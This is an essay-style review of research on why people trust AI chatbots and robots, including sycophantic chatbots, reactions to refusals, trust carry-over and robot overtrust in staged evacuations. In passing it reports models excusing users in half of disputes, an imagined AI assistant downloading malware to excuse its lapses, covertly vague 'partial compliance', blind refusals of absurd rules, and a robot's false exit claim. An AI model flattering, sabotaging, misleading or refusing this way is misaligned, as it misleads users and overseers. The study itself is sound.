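The approving chatbot made participants less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They were 28% less willing in the imagined disputes and 10% less willing in the live conversations. So at least in the disputes where the community had blamed the user, participants gave higher moral ratings to the chatbot whose moral advice was probably worse. They also described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

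People who are sure they are right have some reason to think better of an adviser who agrees with them, as with the writers of books on abortion in Güngör's experiment. But a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence if it would have approved even if they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 forum disputes in which the community had blamed the person asking. On average, the models' responses cleared that person of fault in 51% of the disputes.

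These experiments had no neutral chatbot, and the critical one in the live conversations had instructions to find fault whatever the user had done. The difference in trust may therefore be mostly because participants trusted the critical chatbot less after it criticized them unfairly. Participants also rated the chatbot after talking to it about a quarrel, and they didn't then ask it about anything else. Someone who rates a chatbot as more capable after it takes her side may only mean that it is good at discussing quarrels.

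### When good conduct means saying no

Warmth and agreement please users, but an assistant often has to disappoint them to behave ethically. For example, the assistant refused to write the false invoice that the owner's partner had asked for. An honest assistant also has to tell some users that they are wrong, as the more critical chatbot did in the imagined disputes. If people trust an assistant more when it is agreeable, they may trust it less when it behaves well in these ways. A swindler can also be warm and agreeable, so a user who responds to these qualities isn't necessarily responding to good morals.

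In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react when a chatbot refuses them. Each of 480 participants read eight requests along with an imagined motive. One request was for classic jokes, which the user wanted either for a light-hearted book or to adapt into something offensive. Participants then rated the chatbot's response, which ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer.

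Participants preferred full answers whatever the motive, and the motive had almost no effect even on how ethically appropriate they found the response. Whether the chatbot did what they expected mattered most. But they were imagining themselves making the request, which may have made them more sympathetic to it. The owner, by contrast, watched the assistant refuse someone else, and an onlooker can admire a refusal when she loses nothing by it. This refusal may even have saved her firm from a fraud charge.

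Participants preferred partial compliance to other ways of withholding an answer. In partial compliance, the chatbot gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that appears cooperative and never states that the chatbot is refusing. Users may not realise that it has held anything back, and so may not credit it with behaving well. Partial compliance is also less candid than an open refusal.

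Other refusals come from a lack of knowledge, and these should be better evidence of accuracy. An assistant that declines to answer when it is unsure will probably be right more often when it does answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 599 people that tested whether users make this inference. Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system refused to answer zero, two or four of them, depending on the participant's group. Half of the answers it gave were true and half were false.

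Refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Participants rated those answers similarly whether the system never refused, refused twice or refused four times (p = .79). Their overall evaluations of the system, which included competence and trustworthiness, didn't differ significantly either. They were right not to rate the system higher for refusing, because half its answers were false in every group. They could also judge the answers themselves, rating true ones about 0.8 points higher than false ones on a five-point scale. The questions came in random order, so some answers appeared before any refusal, which would have diluted any effect.

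Participants found even false answers more satisfying than refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when the system refused twice, but had no significant effect when it refused four times. Developers who train their models on user ratings could therefore reward guesses over admissions of ignorance. Although participants rated individual refusals poorly, the refusals did not lower their opinion of the system as a whole, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused.

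A refusal on moral grounds gives users less reason to revise their view of a system's accuracy than an admission of ignorance does. If users gave no extra credit for admitting ignorance, they may give none for refusing a fraud. But "I'm unable to answer" may sound like a technical limit, while refusing to write a false invoice sounds like a matter of principle, and a halo effect would need that impression of principle. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds compared with ordinary answers, but a user who dislikes a refusal may still respect the assistant's judgment.

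But not every refusal shows good judgment. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. A user who sees an assistant enforce an absurd rule may conclude that it is rigid and trust its other answers less. The owner had an easier case to judge, since few people would defend billing for work that never happened. None of these researchers showed participants a clearly ethical refusal and then tested whether they accepted a false answer on another subject.

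## How trust carries over from one task or system to the next

The AI's refusal to write a false invoice can mislead the building firm's owner about tax only if the opinion she formed of the AI carries over to the new subject. Researchers have mostly tested this fourth step of the chain, carry-over, by varying how often an AI is right instead of how well it behaves. That makes the results easier to judge, because researchers can compare people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

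### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI assistant on three kinds of task: deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. Participants did ten trials of each task in random order, for a total of 7,200 trials. On each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one.

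Before the first trial of a task and after every trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. Their first rating in a new task therefore shows what they expected before seeing how the AI did on it. In the main analysis, participants who ended one task with a rating 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 4.3 points. Participants also failed to foresee how much the AI's accuracy would vary. It ranged from 30% to 90% across the three tasks, but participants' average starting ratings, adjusted for their previous belief, were within 3 points of one another.

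The 3 to 4 points probably overstate how much one task influenced the next. Some people trust machines in general, so they will report high trust at the end of one task and the start of another even if the first had no effect on the second. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started their tasks with trust ratings about 8 points higher.

Comparing each participant only with herself removes such differences. In that analysis, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief only 0.4 points higher on the next, which could be due to chance. But this estimate is probably too low, because it rests on two changes of task per person. Someone who happens to start her second task with unusually high expectations will tend to finish it with high expectations too. If she then starts the third task nearer her usual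 level, it will look as if a high belief led to a low one.

The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, because a participant's personality can't have affected which task she did first. For every 10 extra points of AI accuracy in the previous task, participants started the next one 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just done a task where the AI was right 90% of the time started about 5 points higher than someone whose previous task had 30% accuracy. Participants' beliefs moved less than the accuracy did, so the carry-over per point of belief was probably larger. The test still can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task itself, because grammar was always the task with 30% accuracy.

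Participants' beliefs about the AI predicted whether they let it answer. In the base statistical model, a belief 10 points higher went with about 20% higher odds of delegating. Participants who were more confident in themselves delegated less, after Biswas and colleagues adjusted for beliefs about the AI. If the link between belief and delegation is causal, the 5-point difference in belief that carried over from the best task compared with the worst would raise the odds of delegating by about 10%. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate about 52% of the time.

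### How far a belief should move

To judge whether participants learned quickly enough within a task, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial model, an application of Bayes' rule to events that either happen or don't. It treats a belief about accuracy as a tally of imaginary past answers. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. Her tally is 7 right and 3 wrong, and each real answer adds one to it:

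> new belief = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) ÷ (all imagined answers + all observed answers)

If the assistant then gets 5 of its next 10 answers right, her belief should fall to (7 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10), or 60%. If her initial belief had been worth 90 answers instead of 10, it should fall only to 68%. A user who hardly changes her mind may therefore be stubborn or may have had a lot of experience.

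To find out how large each participant's tally was, the researchers asked what she would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. For the user with a tally of ten, the model gives 8 ÷ 11 (73%) and 7 ÷ 11 (64%). With a larger tally, these two numbers would be closer together.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the model prescribed. In the example, a user who moved half as far would end at 65% instead of 60%. The estimate of one half depends on answers to hypothetical questions that many participants found hard to answer consistently. The strictest analysis dropped answers that didn't fit the model, which left 3,430 changes of belief from fewer than half of the trials. Errors in the remaining answers could make people look slow to learn. But looser rules for including answers gave nearly the same result, 47% to 49%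 of the prescribed change.

Trust carries over for longer when users learn slowly. Suppose an earlier task has left a user's estimate of an AI's accuracy on tax questions 9 points too high, and she gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed answers. After she has seen ten tax answers and learned which were right, the excess should fall to 4.5 points. If she learned at half that rate, it would still be nearly 7 points.

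### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat all carry-over as irrational. On their account, a rational user resets her beliefs when she starts a new task, so her beliefs at the end of one task should not predict her beliefs at the start of the next.

An assistant's accuracy in one task may be some guide to its accuracy in another, because the same model does both and its skills may have common causes. A developer with better data, more computing power or more careful testing will probably produce a model that is better at several things. A business owner who had watched the assistant get three simple invoices wrong would be unwise to ignore those mistakes when asking it about tax.

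How much trust she should carry over depends on how strongly accuracy on the two tasks is correlated across the systems she might be using. If accuracy varies equally widely on both tasks and the correlation is 0.3, the best straight-line prediction of accuracy on the second task rises by 3 points for every 10 points on the first. This is the same as the main estimate for the participants. They may have carried over too much trust or too little, but the experiment can't show which without an estimate of the correlation among real systems.

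Carry-over misled people in this experiment, for a reason they could not have known. Each participant saw each of the three accuracy levels once, so the AI always did worse on the tasks that followed its most accurate one. Its accuracy averaged 45% on the task right after the 90% one, and 75% on the task right after the 30% one. Anyone who knew the design should have become less optimistic after seeing the AI do well.

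People are selective about carrying trust from one task to another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that the transfer of trust between a robot's tasks depended on how similar and how difficult the tasks seemed, and on how the robot had performed. This is sensible if tasks that seem similar to a person are also similar for the machine.

People may be worse at predicting how an AI will do from one task to the next than at predicting how a person will. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw an answer to one question and judged whether whoever gave it would get another question right, without knowing whether a person or a language model had answered. Their confidence was a poorer guide to the models' performance than to people's. A likely reason, according to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that people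 judge an AI by what humans find hard. They treat failure at something easy for humans, or success at something hard, as highly informative about the AI's overall performance. A user who watches an assistant solve a problem that would have taken her all day may conclude that it is very unlikely to get a filing date wrong.

People also seem to expect an AI's skills to be more even than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of an AI or another person. Those who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by only 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less across types of question. Other participants learned the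 true scores after every set, and adjusted their estimates mostly within the first four to six sets. After all 16, those paired with a high scorer still rated an AI about 0.6 questions above a similarly accurate human.

By contrast, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a small study, concludes that students set their trust in an AI agent task by task instead of having one level for the whole agent. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least, at 3.10 out of 5, when it emailed a professor, and for that task they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5).

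However, trust can carry over between tasks even when people trust an AI more on one than on another. The owner may trust the assistant less on tax than on letters, but more on tax than she did before the invoice. The students' complaint was also mainly about permission. They disliked the agent acting without showing them first, even when they rated the result as successful, so their low trust in it with email is weak evidence that they doubted its ability to write an email.

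### From one AI to all of them

Beliefs can also carry over between systems. The owner may switch to another company's assistant, or read in the news about misconduct by one she has never used. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested this in two online experiments, with 720 and 684 people. Everyone read about an assistant in an office. In one version, it disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately downloading malicious software to give itself an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

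The first experiment described the assistant as either a chatbot or a human, and participants rated the assistant and others of its kind. In the second, the assistant was called Ezal, and participants also rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows how much the misconduct raised participants' 1-to-7 ratings of how likely each was to act immorally.

| Who misbehaved | Rise for the wrongdoer | Rise for the wider group |
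|---|---|---|
| A chatbot assistant | 1.90 | 1.19 (chatbot assistants) |
| A human assistant | 2.63 | 0.82 (human assistants) |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | 1.10 (AIs in general) |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | 0.10 (humans in general; not significant) |

People thought worse of AIs in general after one AI's misconduct, but one person's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humanity. In the first experiment, where the groups were narrower (chatbots and human assistants), the difference could have been due to chance. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as very similar to one another but know how varied humans are.

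They call this a double standard, but some difference may be reasonable. Adults have met hundreds of people, so a story about one more should hardly change their view of people in general. Most have used only a few AI systems, and products with different names may run on the same company's model or on models trained in similar ways. Misconduct by one system is therefore some evidence about others, though the story about Ezal doesn't justify a drop of any particular size.

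The AI's misconduct led people to rate AIs in general 1.10 points more likely to do wrong but only 0.22 points less likely to do good. People apparently thought that AIs could be both helpful and dangerous.

Distrust caused by an AI's errors also seems to spread to other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures by AI in government, such as mistakes in allocating benefits. People generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human official's. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, asked whether watching one algorithm perform poorly makes people avoid unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, it does. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad experience lowers people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together, which would explain why they avoid the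 unrelated algorithms.

Good conduct might spread in the same way, but Manoli and colleagues didn't test a version in which the assistant did something admirable, or ask how competent anyone seemed. They cite research in which friendly contact with one member of an unfamiliar social group often improved people's opinion of the whole group. In an investment game run by Jiang and colleagues, the bots' generosity apparently raised players' expectations of the human candidates too, which hints at a similar effect with AI.

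### Whether bad news counts for more than good

Much of the evidence on how trust carries over between systems concerns failures. If bad news changes people's opinions of machines much more than good news does, an assistant's good conduct may affect trust in other systems less than its errors and misconduct do.

The best-known evidence that people react strongly to a machine's errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model did the same task. Before the paid part of the study, some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would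 determine their bonus.

Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, the model's average error was 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform them. They also had less confidence in it (2.49 out of 5 for those who saw only the model's results, against 3.04 for those who saw no results). Participants who saw only their own, larger errors had slightly less confidence in themselves than those who saw no results (2.47 against 2.70), but that difference could be due to chance. In two further studies with airline passenger numbers, the model made about half as much error as the participants, but seeing its results again made people less likely to choose it.

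Participants may have been right to lose confidence in the model. Someone who expects a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect should think less of it after learning that it is typically wrong by 23 percentile points. Their mistake was to then bet on the human forecaster, who was worse. Most of them did this even though, after seeing the model's results, they were about as confident in it as in the human. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who avoid an algorithm because they think it is less able from people who dislike choosing one. Dietvorst and colleagues seem to have found people of both kinds.

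People aren't averse to algorithms from the start. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks. This is compatible with Dietvorst's finding, because participants in that study also had more confidence in the model than in human forecasts until they saw it make mistakes. When someone already expects an AI to do well, an error can lower their trust more than a success can raise it.

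The Beta-Binomial model also predicts a larger reaction to errors than to successes, without assuming any aversion. Suppose a user believes an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten observed answers. A correct answer should raise her estimate to 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, while a wrong one should lower it to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. The error should therefore change her estimate about nine times as much as the success. As with refusals and lapses, the unexpected event is the stronger evidence, so a larger reaction to errors doesn't in itself show that people treat machines unfairly.

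A recent experiment with generative AI found a milder reaction. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The table compares their average bids with what they would win on average if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had just seen.

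| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Four extra errors lowered the tool's value by 20 cents but lowered the average bid by only 6 cents. Participants were cautious even about the tool that was right nine times in ten, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write the instructions it needed. But they did not abandon the tool that failed half the time. Their response looks more like the slow learning in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues than a sudden loss of trust.

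The kind of error may matter more than the number. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it make "blatant" mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complicated ones, but they detected no such difference. Their participants could compare each diagram with a sketch of what it should have been, so the errors on complicated diagrams may have been just as blatant. The owner would find errors harder to spot in the answers to most of her tax questions. She would probably notice if the assistant gave her a deadline of February 30, but probably not if the deadline was wrong by a month.

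None of these experiments compared a good act with a bad one of equal weight and then measured trust in a different task. Biswas and colleagues estimated a single learning rate for right and wrong answers, so their results can't show whether disappointment carries over more than satisfaction. Both effects must have been small in their data, though, because even the difference between the best and worst possible previous task was only 5 points.

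### Trust among regular users

If carry-over builds up over months of use, surveys might show more general confidence in AI among people who use it often. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about chatbots as a source of information on climate change, elections, health, legal matters, personal relationships and public services. People who used chatbots at least once a week had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the subject, after adjustment for age, gender, education and politics.

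Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. On legal matters, 69% of all respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat, and about 68% of the sample were regular users. If the odds were four times as high for regular users, roughly 79% of them trusted chatbots on the law, compared with 48% of everyone else. The gap is still large, and chatbot use predicted trust far better than any of the other characteristics.

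Carry-over could explain this, if people who find a chatbot useful for emails come to trust it on the law, but there are other possible explanations. People who already trusted chatbots may have started using them more as a result. A general liking for technology could lead to both frequent use and high trust, as it apparently led to high starting beliefs among the participants of Biswas and colleagues. Regular users may also have asked chatbots about legal matters and found the answers good, in which case their trust would come from experience with that subject. And people who had a bad experience may have stopped using chatbots, leaving the satisfied ones as regular users.

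In the survey, people's trust in chatbots also varied by subject. Only 38% trusted them at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 63% to 71% on the other five subjects. Trust could still carry over between subjects, because regular users were more trusting on relationships as well. Each respondent rated only two of the six subjects, so the survey provides little evidence on whether someone who trusts chatbots more on one subject also trusts them more on all the others. Enock and Margetts didn't measure how accurate chatbots were on any of the subjects, and regular users may have judged chatbots' accuracy better than people who had barely tried one.

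## Following faulty robots in simulated emergencies

The last step in the chain is reliance, when the owner writes the tax date in her calendar without checking it. She might have done that even if she had never seen the assistant refuse to write the invoice. In staged emergencies, people followed robots they had just watched fail, which is some evidence that people rely on machines without good reason.

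None of these robots did anything admirable, so the experiments can't show whether good conduct leads people to trust an AI too much. The behavior participants saw should have lowered their trust. The experiments show how much people may rely on a machine without having formed any impression of its morals. Such reliance could instead explain why the owner didn't check the calendar entry.

### Smoke in the hallway

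Robinette, Li and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants efficiently and the other half badly, for instance by going into the wrong room and driving around in a circle twice.

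While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway the volunteer had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

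All 26 people followed the robot. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just led them astray. They then tested other failures on another 16 people in three small follow-up studies. In two of them, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter announced that it was broken. In the third, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in.

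| What the robot did | People | What they did in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Guided them efficiently | 13 | All followed it |
| Guided them badly | 13 | All followed it |
| Broke down on the way (two studies) | 10 | All followed it or stood by it |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | Two went in, two waited beside the robot, two left by the marked exit |

The figures for the dark room come from Gizmodo, which also reports that all six people said afterwards they wouldn't trust the robot again. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed followed it or stood by it. The two exceptions were the people who left the dark room for the exit, so all ten people whose robot broke down must have stayed with it.

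People in the main experiment had some reason to follow the robot. The hallway they had entered through was full of smoke, and the robot was pointing to a real exit in another direction. Someone who didn't know the building could reasonably suppose that an emergency robot had information about where the fire was, even if it was bad at finding conference rooms. The dark room is a clearer case of overtrust, but only six people faced it, and two of them walked away.

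The experiment also can't show that the robot's mistakes had no effect on trust. Everyone in both groups followed it, but that doesn't show whether the groups trusted it equally. A volunteer whose confidence in the robot fell from 95% to 70% would still have followed it if she thought she was less likely to find her own way out through the smoke. The groups were also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just guided them badly, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18.

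People's own answers are weak evidence of whether they trusted the robot. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this from what they had just done. Someone who has just followed a robot through a building may also find it awkward to say that she didn't trust it.

### Similar mistakes on a screen

The result surprised the researchers partly because their own computer simulations had suggested the opposite. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments with 106 and 129 people. Each participant had to find the way out of a virtual maze twice, and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide. An efficient robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, a circuitous one took 90 seconds, and a third kind stopped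 in a corner with no exit. Some participants could earn a bonus for getting out quickly, while others had to imagine an emergency they would survive only by escaping in time.

After a robot had guided them badly, participants were 53% less likely to say they trusted it than those who had used a good one. Whether participants said they trusted the robot mostly matched whether they chose to use it (a correlation of 0.745). In a later summary, Wagner and colleagues report that a single failure cut use of the robot by 50% in the imagined emergency, but by only 30% when a bonus was at stake. Some people in the bonus version kept using a robot they said they didn't trust, because they thought it was better than no guide. People in the smoke experiment may have reasoned the same way, so following the robot doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it.

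People also had to notice the failure before they could react to it. In pilot studies for the maze experiments, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was and then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants didn't understand that it had gone wrong. The researchers dropped both robots and kept failures that people could recognise.

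A later simulation resembled the smoke experiment much more closely than the maze did. A robot met each participant at the entrance to a virtual office building and led the way to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route. An unexpected emergency followed, and the robot offered to guide the participant out. According to Wagner and colleagues, far fewer people accepted if the robot had taken the long route. The smoke experiment was an attempt to recreate this scenario with a real robot in a real building.

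Researchers at Penn State, where Wagner had moved, later added a crowd to the simulation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, the robot led people in a figure eight around some office cubicles on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, animated characters ran towards an exit on the left while the robot pointed to an equally distant one on the right. With no message from the robot, 12% of participants followed it and 78% followed the crowd. Nayyar and Wagner had obtained that result in an earlier experiment, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019).

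Another 240 people saw the robot display one of four messages:

| The robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Asked them to follow | 22% |
| Asked them to follow because it was a robot | 25% |
| Asked them to follow because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| Asked them to follow because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The last message persuaded significantly more people to follow the robot than the bare request did, and almost as many followed the robot as followed the crowd. The message was mostly false, since neither exit was closer. Participants had just watched this robot drive in a figure eight, yet many still accepted its claim to know the building.

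Everyone in these experiments saw the robot make the same mistake, so the experiments can't show how many people would have followed a robot that had gone straight to the meeting room. The 12% may have more to do with crowds than with faulty robots. Participants in the smoke experiment had nobody else to follow.

### Later tests with real and virtual robots

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest physical follow-up. A two-armed robot led each of 14 people to a room in an office building. After the person had read for four minutes, smoke alarms went off and the robot gestured towards a distant exit that the person had never used. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot. The participants were 20 to 65 years old, so students were not the only people willing to follow a robot.

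This was one condition in a study of 114 people designed to predict how evacuees move. The robot apparently made no mistakes on the way to the room, so the experiment supports the finding that most people follow an emergency robot but doesn't test whether they follow one that has failed. No one seems to have independently repeated the smoke experiment with a faulty robot, so the evidence that people follow a robot that has failed still comes from 29 people in one building.

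Such experiments are hard to run because researchers have to frighten people convincingly without endangering them, and get an ethics board's approval. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues therefore staged the emergency in virtual reality. A robot gives the participant a tour of a university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. A gunman then attacks. The robot gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit near the gunman, although other people are escaping through closer ones.

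The design addresses two objections to the smoke experiment. Participants practise walking wherever they like, and the robot tells them beforehand that they can use any exit they see, so they have less reason to feel obliged to follow it. Some participants face the attack after the robot has switched itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical studies, but they give no figures. They also cite the figure-eight experiment as evidence from real-world simulations, although it took place on a screen and most people in its no-message condition ignored the robot.

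Outside emergencies, studies differ on whether a robot's failures raise or lower trust. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, trust in a wearable robot that helps people grip objects fell significantly after it made errors. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust unexpectedly rose after a robot's failures and was still rising at the next measurement. People may simply have become more comfortable with the robot over time.

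### A friend's letters and a locked dormitory

People also comply with robots outside emergencies. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant received the guest instead. With some guests the robot moved smoothly and carried out their choices correctly, while with others it got their choices wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

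The robot then asked the guest to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. It also gave the guest the password to the friend's account. Guests rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on whether they could undo the act than on whether the robot worked properly.

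If each group had 20 people, even a drop in compliance from 90% to 60% might not have been statistically significant, so the robot's faults may still have had a moderate effect. The robot's requests also make the study harder to compare with the smoke experiment. Misunderstanding instructions shows poor skill, but asking a guest to throw out someone else's mail looks more like bad conduct, and people complied with that request too.

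Salem and colleagues examined the guests' reasons in a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. Twenty-six of the 40 gave answers that amounted to following orders without thinking, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Nobody had asked the guests directly whether the experiment had influenced them, so it may have influenced more than eight.

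Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, put a robot outside two Harvard dormitories to see how people treat it when they don't know anyone is studying them. Residents need a card to get in, and signs tell them not to let strangers follow them through the door. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which asked people to let it in.

Only 3 of 16 people who were alone agreed to let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. The cookies were branded as coming from Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. The robot had no record of success or failure, so people had little to judge it by except how it looked and what it said.

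In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they had helped it anyway. The wording of the questions may partly explain this high proportion. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused, and people are more likely to list their worries in response to the first question. People who mentioned a bomb and people who didn't also differed in how often they helped, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

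Booth and colleagues count every decision to let the robot in as overtrust. Yet one participant said she let it in only to share a video of it, and others may have found it rude to refuse a robot that said please. These people relied on the robot to be safe, in the sense that harm would have followed if it had been dangerous, but they may never have formed an opinion about whether it was.

### Why people followed

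Participants in the smoke experiment may have followed the robot because it presented itself as an authority. Booth and colleagues recount that several of them said the lit "Emergency Guide Robot" sign made it seem more legitimate. The cookie delivery supports this explanation, since giving the robot a plausible job raised the share of individuals who helped it from 19% to 76%. The figure-eight experiment supports it less well. There, 32% of participants complied when the robot called itself an emergency robot and 22% when it made a bare request, a difference that could be due to chance.

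Time pressure may also be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the whole pattern. Many people in the smoke experiment didn't notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may have narrowed their attention to the most obvious route. They add that the experiment may not have measured trust, because people who don't realise they have a choice may not be trusting anyone. But people in the maze were also timed and still turned down a robot that had failed them, while guests in Salem's house complied without a time limit.

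*The Development of Overtrust* proposes that real danger makes people hand over responsibility to a robot, while people who feel safe at a computer can be more critical. This would explain why the smoke experiment and the simulations had such different results. However, several people in the smoke experiment said they hadn't felt in immediate danger, and others had thought the smoke was part of the experiment. In the maze, describing the task as an emergency made people more reluctant to use the robot, though an imagined emergency is a weak test of how fear affects people.

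A simpler difference is that people in the maze experiment had to tell the software whether they wanted the robot. Someone who has to answer that question will probably think about how the robot did last time. In the smoke experiment, volunteers had to think of an alternative themselves. The crowd in the figure-eight experiment also made an alternative visible, and most people took it.

Physical presence may matter too. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were willing to throw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video from another room. If presence made the difference, the smoke experiment is a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot. The owner's assistant is on a screen, like the maze robots, and people did respond when those robots failed.

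The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that have more to do with the setting than with robots. Participants may have known that nobody would put them in real danger, or they may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The dormitory study rules out some of these explanations, since its participants didn't know about the experiment until it was over. But they were also mostly students, their building had a security guard, and most of those who met the undisguised robot alone didn't help it.

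The robot's failure may have seemed minor, since driving around in a circle delayed the volunteers only a little. *A matter of consequences* describes an interactive story with 154 participants and a three-week study of 6 people with a physical robot. It reports that errors damaged trust most when they came early and had severe consequences. The robot in the smoke experiment erred early, but its error harmed no one. This may be why the researchers could deter people from following it only by having it make errors during the emergency itself.

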